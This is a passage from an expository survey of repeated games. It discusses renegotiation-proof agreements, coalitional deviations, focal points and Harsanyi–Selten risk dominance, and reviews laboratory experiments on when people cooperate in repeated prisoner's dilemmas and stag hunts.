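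Grim trigger is not WRP, and it also fails Pearce's test. By his argument, the players could not credibly return to grim trigger, because it would leave them facing permanent defection again after the next offence. They could instead switch to the agreement with one period of mutual defection, which never gives either player less than 1.

Pearce's concept, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, compares the continuations of an agreement with the worst continuation of each rival agreement. At δ = 1/2, the joint punishment passes Pearce's test because no equilibrium can guarantee both players more than 1 after every history. Milder punishments are enough to deter patient players. To deter defection from steady cooperation, a punishment must lower a deviator's average payoff to 3 − 1/δ, which is about 1.89 at δ = 0.9. In general, the welfare loss from Pearce's requirement vanishes as δ approaches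 1.

When a punishment hurts one player and benefits the other, the players may disagree about which continuation is worst. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, address this in symmetric games by assuming equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a low continuation payoff only if another self-enforcing agreement gives every player more after every history. At δ = 1/2, the van Damme punishment gives the defector only 0.5, so players cannot use it to object to a joint punishment that gives each of them 1. Under WRP, however, only the van Damme punishment is acceptable.

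Under WRP, players trust the original agreement again as soon as they have forgiven a breach of it, whereas Pearce assumes that players expect their future selves to reason as they do now. Pearce's assumption seems more natural for players who have just seen a threat fail, but it permits punishments that all the players want to stop.

### When players refuse a better deal

All these tests assume that players will accept a credible proposal if it makes everyone better off. Whether they would accept it depends on what happens if somebody refuses, or agrees and then cheats.

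Farrell and Maskin describe two accounts from the late 1980s, by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim, in which the original agreement remains in force as a social norm, and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. Suppose the players agree to skip the joint punishment at δ = 1/2 and cooperate at once. Player 2 can defect anyway and get 3 instead of 2. He then insists on the norm, under which he was supposed to defect in that period, so he is not punished and cooperation resumes. Player 1 can reason in the same way, so neither can rely on the other's forgiveness. In Asheim's account, this protection extends to cases where both players have departed from the norm, because the norm prescribes no punishment for simultaneous defections.

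Grim trigger has no such protection in the example game. If a player cheated after being forgiven, permanent defection would return, and this threat is enough to sustain the new cooperation when δ is at least 1/3. But a norm that players can always restore excludes few payoffs, so much of the folk theorem returns. DeMarzo finds that every efficient payoff above the minimax can survive in any game, and that in a class of two-player games, patient players can achieve every payoff above the minimax.

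The players can also punish whoever proposes a change. Suppose that player 1 may make a proposal just before the joint punishment begins, and that player 2 can accept or refuse. She could propose that they both cooperate at once, which would give them 2 each. If he refuses, they treat her as the offender, and she has to cooperate alone for a period before joint cooperation resumes. Refusing gives him 2.5 and leaves her with 0.5. He would refuse, so she makes no proposal and gets 1. People can therefore remain in an arrangement they all dislike even if they know everything relevant and can talk freely. To get this result, a model must specify exactly who may propose, who may refuse, and how later play depends on what they do.

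Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, add money and bargaining power. Every period starts with a negotiation in which the players can pay each other. If they agree, they choose the highest total payoff they can sustain, and each player gets their disagreement payoff plus a fixed share of the gain from agreeing. If talks fail, no money changes hands and the players follow a plan that may be bad for both until they negotiate again. Under renegotiation-proofness, players in effect behave the same way whether or not they agree, so bargaining power plays no role.

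In the example game, suppose that δ = 1/2 and their method gives the players equal shares of the gain from bargaining. If player 1 defects and talks then fail, she has to cooperate alone for one period, which gives average payoffs from then on of 0.5 for her and 2.5 for player 2. Cooperating at once raises their total from 3 to 4, and they split the gain, so she gets 1 and he gets 3. To reach these payoffs, she pays him 2 immediately and they cooperate as before. Bargaining thus weakens the punishment by raising her payoff after a defection from 0.5 to 1. Cooperation therefore requires δ to be at least 1/2, whereas 1/3 is enough without bargaining.

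Miller and Watson prove that such an equilibrium, which they call contractual, exists at every δ if the stage game is finite. They also prove that all contractual equilibria have the same total payoff, though its division between the players can vary. In the example game with equal shares and δ at 1/2 or above, the total is 4, and player 1 may get anything from 1 to 3. In some games the total depends heavily on bargaining power, which an analyst has to know in advance.

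Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, also obtain a specific prediction for the division. In their model, players can offer each other enforceable contracts for the rest of the game, and each player might be one of a rich set of behavioural types. Contracts alone do not settle the division, since a folk theorem still applies. The result is of limited help in relationships that no court can enforce, which is where repeated games are most useful.

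### Groups within the group

With three or more players, some can make a deal without the rest. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin are not convinced that WRP and SRP are the right concepts for larger groups, even though their theorems extend to that case.

In the model of Ali and Liu's *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2026), any subgroup can depart from the plan together for one period, but its members cannot commit to what they will do later. They also cannot change what everyone expects to happen after the deviation, which distinguishes these deviations from renegotiation. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no subgroup has a deviation that benefits all its members.

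They illustrate it with three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room for two. Ann likes Bella best, Bella likes Carol best and Carol likes Ann best. Each gets 3 from sharing with her favourite, 2 from sharing with the other and 1 from being alone. In a single period no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. But if the three decide every month, they can agree that after such a move Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. By moving, Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 every month after that, instead of 2 every month, so she stays with Ann if δ is at least 1/2.

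Making one member worse off is enough to deter a group from deviating, because the others cannot deviate without her. Ali and Liu call her the scapegoat. They prove that patient players can use such punishments to sustain every feasible payoff above their minimax payoffs, as long as no two players have equivalent payoffs, where one player's payoff is always a rescaled version of the other's. Under this condition, requiring protection against deviations by subgroups rules out almost none of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

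The exception is a group whose interests coincide exactly. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. If w is the lowest payoff in any coalitional equilibrium, they can always choose that action together now and get at least (1 − δ) + δw. Hence w must be at least 1, and they always coordinate. The argument fails if their interests conflict even slightly, because a punishment can then hurt one of them more than the other.

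Ali and Liu also apply their concept to the example game. A plan in which both players always act alike is not a coalitional equilibrium at any δ, because the players would jointly deviate from mutual defection. This rules out grim trigger, and it also rules out permanent defection, which WRP allows. Plans can still use punishments that treat the players differently.

Secret payments can make a subgroup much harder to punish. In another of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm buys goods worth 10 per period from two suppliers with no costs. Either supplier could meet the whole demand, so if the game lasted one period, the firm would keep all 10. With δ = 2/3 and payments that everyone can see, the players can sustain a split of 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier. If the firm and one supplier cut out the other and the firm takes at least 4, the suppliers get nothing from then on. The supplier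 who joined in would average at most 6/3 = 2, less than her usual 3, so she refuses. If the firm takes less than 4, nothing changes afterwards, so the firm only loses money.

If the payments are secret, the others cannot tell how the two divided the gain. The firm can then give the supplier all 10 in the first period, an average of 10/3, and keep everything afterwards, an average of 20/3. Both do better than under the agreement. Ali and Liu show that a subgroup that can pay its members secretly acts like a single player, and in this example only the one-period outcome survives.

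Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study renegotiation in a community whose members meet in pairs. If everyone observes every meeting, a defector can make amends by doing her next partner a favour for nothing in return, while all other pairs keep cooperating. Requiring renegotiation-proofness then does not reduce the community's gains from cooperation. If each pair observes only its own meetings, two partners may secretly agree to resume cooperation when the equilibrium requires them to stop. Preventing such deals does reduce the gains, but the share lost goes to zero as the community grows. These results assume that the pattern of cooperation is stationary when nobody deviates.

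### An experiment on talking after a defection

If players cannot resist forgiving a defector, letting them talk again should make cooperation harder. Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, using a two-period collusion game with random rematching between games. Subjects chose Low, Medium or High in the first period, and collusion could be an equilibrium if they expected to punish cheating in the second. The treatments varied how freely subjects could communicate, and one allowed renegotiation.

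Cooper and Kühn estimated the treatment effects from each subject's first-period choices in rounds 11 to 20, after ten rounds of experience. They found that the possibility of renegotiation increased collusion, the opposite of what Ray's two-round example would suggest. One possible reason is that a conversation after cheating lets victims reproach the cheater, a punishment they can inflict without lowering their own payoff and that the payoff table leaves out. The experiment bears most directly on games with a known last round. In an endless game, WRP allows cooperation when the punishment benefits the victim, so more collusion among people who can talk again would not by itself contradict it.

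## Focal points and Harsanyi and Selten's theory

For patient players in the example game, the tests for renegotiation leave a range of efficient agreements. Most people would still expect two players with identical payoffs to settle on (2, 2). Thomas Schelling discussed such expectations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without a prior arrangement. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Another place and time would have worked just as well if both people had chosen them, but these stood out, and each person could expect the other to see that. Such a choice is called a focal point.

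In a repeated game, several features can make an equilibrium stand out. Equal division favours (2, 2) over (2.6, 0.2). Cooperating in every period is simpler than a five-period cycle, and players who have taken turns will probably expect to go on doing so. But a focal point only coordinates expectations, so it cannot sustain a plan that is not an equilibrium. When δ is below 1/3, cooperation fails however natural it seems. Equality and simplicity also cannot settle the choice between permanent cooperation and permanent defection, which are equally simple and treat the players alike. And if two firms have different costs, equal market shares give them unequal profits, so each firm can argue for equal shares or equal profits, whichever suits it.

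The main objection to focal points is that salience depends on facts the model omits, such as the names of the strategies and the players' shared history. Two pairs of players with the same payoffs and δ may therefore behave differently. An economist who looks for the focal point only after seeing the outcome will nearly always find one, so the theory again rules out nothing.

However, experimenters can vary these facts and predict the results. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich did this in 2008 and found that a prominent label coordinates people well when both gain equally, but that even a tiny difference in who gains more can cause many coordination failures. The same problem may arise in repeated games, where the players' interests conflict all along the efficient edge.

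### Does a precedent carry over?

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, tested the effect of precedent by varying only the payoff T in the following stage game.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 20 | 0, T |
| Y | T, 0 | 10, 10 |

If T is above 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which X means cooperating. If T is between 10 and 20, it is a stag hunt, a game in which both players choosing X is an equilibrium even in a single round, and so is both players choosing Y.

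The 140 subjects played in 14 fixed groups of ten, and a computer formed new pairs within each group every round. After each round, the game continued with probability 5/6, decided by a die roll. Each group played about thirty rounds of one game, then about thirty of the other, and then returned to the first. T changed between 30 and 10 in some groups and between 25 and 15 in the rest.

Groups that started with the prisoner's dilemma at T = 30 chose X 11% of the time. They chose it 99% of the time in the stag hunt that followed, and 9% of the time when the prisoner's dilemma came back. Groups that played in the opposite order chose X 99%, 7% and 100% of the time. With T at 25 and 15, the swings followed the same pattern but were smaller. No group carried cooperation over from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma, but two groups, both with T at 25 and 15, carried over a habit of choosing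 Y.

This was a hard test for precedent because partners changed every round, so players could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if one defection would spread through the whole group. Precedent seems to matter more when the game stays the same. Duffy and Fehr describe a 1991 experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which players chose numbers from 1 to 7 and earned more the closer their number was to the group's median. All seven numbers were equilibria, and the median in later rounds equalled the median in the first.

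### One solution for every finite game

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to do without such facts. Their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) assigns a single equilibrium to every game with finitely many players and strategies. The solution may depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on labels or precedents (van Damme 2002, *Strategic equilibrium*). Their procedure first simplifies the game, for example by removing inferior strategies, and then compares the remaining equilibria by two criteria.

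Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player. In the stag hunt with T = 15, it favours (X, X), which gives each player 20 instead of 10.

Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure which one the others will play. A player who deviates alone from (X, X) gets 15 instead of 20, a loss of 5, while one who deviates alone from (Y, Y) loses 10. X is the better choice only if the other player chooses X with probability at least 10/(5 + 10) = 2/3. A player who thinks both choices equally likely should choose Y, so (Y, Y) is risk-dominant. In games with two players and two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. Here the product is 25 for (X, X) and 100 for (Y, Y).

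Hans Carlsson and van Damme found another reason for this rule in 1993. Suppose that the players observe the payoffs with a little noise, and that for some possible payoffs Y is the best choice whatever the other player does. A player who observes payoffs close to these will think the other is very likely to choose Y, and so will choose Y too. The same reasoning then applies to payoffs a little further away, and so on. A similar chain starts from payoffs at which X is always best. The two chains meet exactly where risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other.

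For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi (1987), in *The tracing procedure*, called "a self-correcting reasoning procedure". In the stag hunt it has three steps:

1. Each player makes a first guess about the other. Player 1 assumes that player 2 assigns some probability to (X, X) being the solution, and treats every value of that probability as equally likely. Player 2 would choose X only if the value were above 2/3, so player 1 expects him to choose X with probability 1/3. Player 2 reasons in the same way.
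2. Each player plans a best reply to this guess. Since 1/3 is less than 2/3, both plan to choose Y.
3. The players gradually shift weight from their first guesses to each other's actual plans, and change their own plans whenever something else becomes better. Once all the weight is on the actual plans, these form an equilibrium. Here nobody changes, and the result is (Y, Y).

With other first guesses, plans can change during the procedure. Suppose player 1 expects X with probability 0.8 and player 2 expects it with probability 0.5. Player 1 then plans X and player 2 plans Y. When the weight on actual plans reaches 1/6, player 1 switches to Y. Player 2 would not have switched to X until the weight reached 1/3, so the procedure again ends at (Y, Y).

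When the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance, so they choose (X, X) in the stag hunt. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that players could not make sure of this outcome by talking first. Whatever player 1 plans to do, she gains if player 2 chooses X. She gets 20 instead of 0 if she chooses X herself, and 15 instead of 10 if she chooses Y. She would therefore urge him to choose X in either case, so he learns nothing about her plan from hearing it.

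Harsanyi and Selten accepted that talk might not be enough. They thought players could rely on payoff dominance only if it was part of their idea of rationality from the start. But the two disagreed about whether payoff dominance should take priority over risk dominance, as Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) note in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that put risk dominance first.

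### What happens to threats

Harsanyi and Selten also require the solution to be the same in any two subgames with the same structure. This removes threats from repeated games. In Ray's two-round game, the second round has the same structure whatever happened in the first, so the players must always play the same equilibrium there. They therefore cannot punish a first-round deviation, so they cannot start with A.

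In an infinitely repeated game, the game that remains after any history has the same structure as the whole game. If the requirement applied, players would have to behave the same way in every period, whatever had happened before. The only equilibria that satisfy this condition repeat an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the example game means permanent defection at every δ. Weak renegotiation-proofness is less strict because it allows some threats. Payoff dominance, however, favours cooperation over permanent defection once δ reaches 1/3, so the theory would contradict itself if it were extended to infinite repetition without changes.

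Harsanyi and Selten defined their theory only for finite games, so they did not face this contradiction. Blonski and Spagnolo explain that the tracing procedure cannot be extended directly either. The procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria as the players shift weight to each other's actual plans. In finite games this path is almost always unique because the equilibria are isolated. The equilibria of infinite games are not isolated, so there may be no unique path. The theory therefore makes no prediction for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and economists who speak of risk dominance there are using a simplified version.

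### Grim trigger against permanent defection

Blonski and Spagnolo simplify the game by comparing a cooperative equilibrium only with permanent defection. In the example game, suppose each player must choose between grim trigger and defecting for ever. At δ = 0.4, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Grim trigger | Permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2, 2 | −0.6, 1.8 |
| Permanent defection | 1.8, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

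This is a stag hunt. To find out when grim trigger is the better choice, let p be the probability that the other player chooses it. Cooperating in the first period costs a player 1, whatever the other does. If the other player has also chosen grim trigger, she then gets 2 instead of 0 in every later period, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in the first. If he defects, she defects from then on as well and loses nothing more. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good as permanent defection if

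p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ p\* = (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The critical belief p\* is 1 at δ = 1/3, the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium. At δ = 0.4 it is 0.75, so a player should cooperate only if she is at least 75% sure that the other will. It falls to 1/2 at δ = 1/2 and to about 0.06 at δ = 0.9. Cooperation is risk-dominant when p\* is below 1/2, which requires δ above 1/2. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, payoff dominance favours cooperation but risk dominance favours defection.

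Risk dominance also depends on what a player loses by cooperating alone, which doesn't affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium. If a lone cooperator gets −3 instead of −1, grim trigger is still an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is above 2/3. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived the same critical discount factor from a set of axioms, and their experiment supported it.

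The restriction to two strategies needs justifying, because players can choose from infinitely many. Blonski and Spagnolo argue that grim trigger can represent all cooperative strategies, since none does better against a cooperator or a permanent defector. But a player might also defect first and cooperate later. This fails against grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, but it can work against tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move.

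Suppose the other player uses either tit for tat, with probability p, or permanent defection. A player can defect in the first period and then cooperate from the second period on only if the other player cooperated in the first. Against tit for tat she gets 3, then −1, then 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.4 this averages 1.88, which is more than the 1.8 she would get by defecting for ever. Against a permanent defector she loses nothing. When she has this option, cooperating from the start is best only if p is at least 1/(3δ). At δ = 0.4 this threshold is 0.83, compared with 0.75 without the option, and it falls to 1/2 only at δ = 2/3. The usual threshold of 1/2 therefore depends on how forgiving the players expect each other to be.

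There may be other reasons for the same threshold. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that above this threshold there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise otherwise. This equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs and imperfect monitoring.

### Predicting cooperation between two players

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. After every round, the game continued with probability δ. Once the students had more than a hundred rounds of experience, they cooperated in the first round of a game 5.5% of the time when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 22.5% when it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant,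 and 70.6% when it was both.

Payoff dominance would predict cooperation in both of the latter cases, so risk dominance predicts behaviour much better. Still, in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, it was lower in the last game than in the first. Tit for tat and permanent defection accounted for about 80% of the experienced students' behaviour, so these two strategies may describe most players. The estimated share of grim trigger, which unlike tit for tat never forgives a defection, was not statistically significant.

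Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, then combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the fifteenth game, the first-round cooperation rate was 63% where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20% where it was not. Cooperation also increases as p\* falls further below 1/2, but above 1/2 the exact value makes little difference to experienced players.

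They also estimated cooperation for a game with rescaled payoffs from the example game. In the first repeated game, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases estimated cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the estimates are 20% at δ = 0.105, 50% at δ = 0.5 and 81% at δ = 0.895. Experience makes people respond much more to δ. Because the estimates come from a smooth curve, they cannot show whether cooperation jumps at a threshold.

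### Larger groups and conversation

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2024), Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues extended the measure to larger groups. Each player got $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected, and cooperating cost either $9 or $1. A cooperator got the full benefit only if all the others cooperated too. With δ = 3/4 and a cost of $9, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player believes that all the others will cooperate with probability at least 1/3, so p\* is 1/3 in a pair. In a group of four, if each of the others cooperates independently with probability p, then p³ must be at least 1/3, so p\* rises to 0.69.

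The main treatments had 252 subjects. The results below are from the last five of twenty games.

| Group size | Cost of cooperating | p\* | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in all four treatments, and group size has no effect on the discount factor it requires. But at the higher cost, cooperation almost disappeared when groups had four members instead of two. In later rounds, the two treatments with p\* = 0.33 had similar cooperation rates, as the measure predicts. The measure predicted first-round choices less well, since these were much more cooperative at the lower cost even when p\* was the same.

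The definition of risk dominance also matters for groups larger than two. In the groups of ten, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player put the probability that all nine others would cooperate at 1/27 or more. If each of them cooperates with probability 1/2, the chance that all nine do is only about 1/500, so the measure used by Boczoń and colleagues favours defection. Harsanyi and Selten's original definition favours cooperation. By a formula that van Damme gives for stag hunts with many players, it requires only that (1 − 1/27)⁹, or about 0.71, be greater than 1/27. In the last five games, no group of ten achieved full cooperation.

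The influence of precedent again faded when the game changed. First-round cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 60% when subjects moved from groups of four to pairs halfway through a session, and fell gradually to 17% when they moved from pairs to groups of four.

The measure made the wrong prediction for a treatment in which a group of four needed only two members to cooperate to succeed. Each player would rather be one of the two who defect, and no belief about the others makes grim trigger the best choice, so the measure predicts less success than when all four must cooperate. These groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, while groups that needed all four to cooperate never succeeded.

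Behaviour changed far more when Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four at the higher cost chat freely before each game. First-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to at least 95%, and cooperation in later rounds reached about 80%. Aumann's argument suggests that such talk should make no difference, because a player who plans to defect also wants the others to cooperate. But besides announcing a plan, a free conversation may show that the others understand the game or make them easier to trust.

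A measure based on payoffs and δ alone therefore works only when players have to guess what the others will do. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different critical discount factor for players who can talk first. Talking also helps sustain cooperation only if cooperation is an equilibrium. When Boczoń and colleagues lowered δ to 1/2, where cooperation was only just an equilibrium, groups that could chat cooperated 30% of the time in the first round but only 4.4% of the time afterwards.
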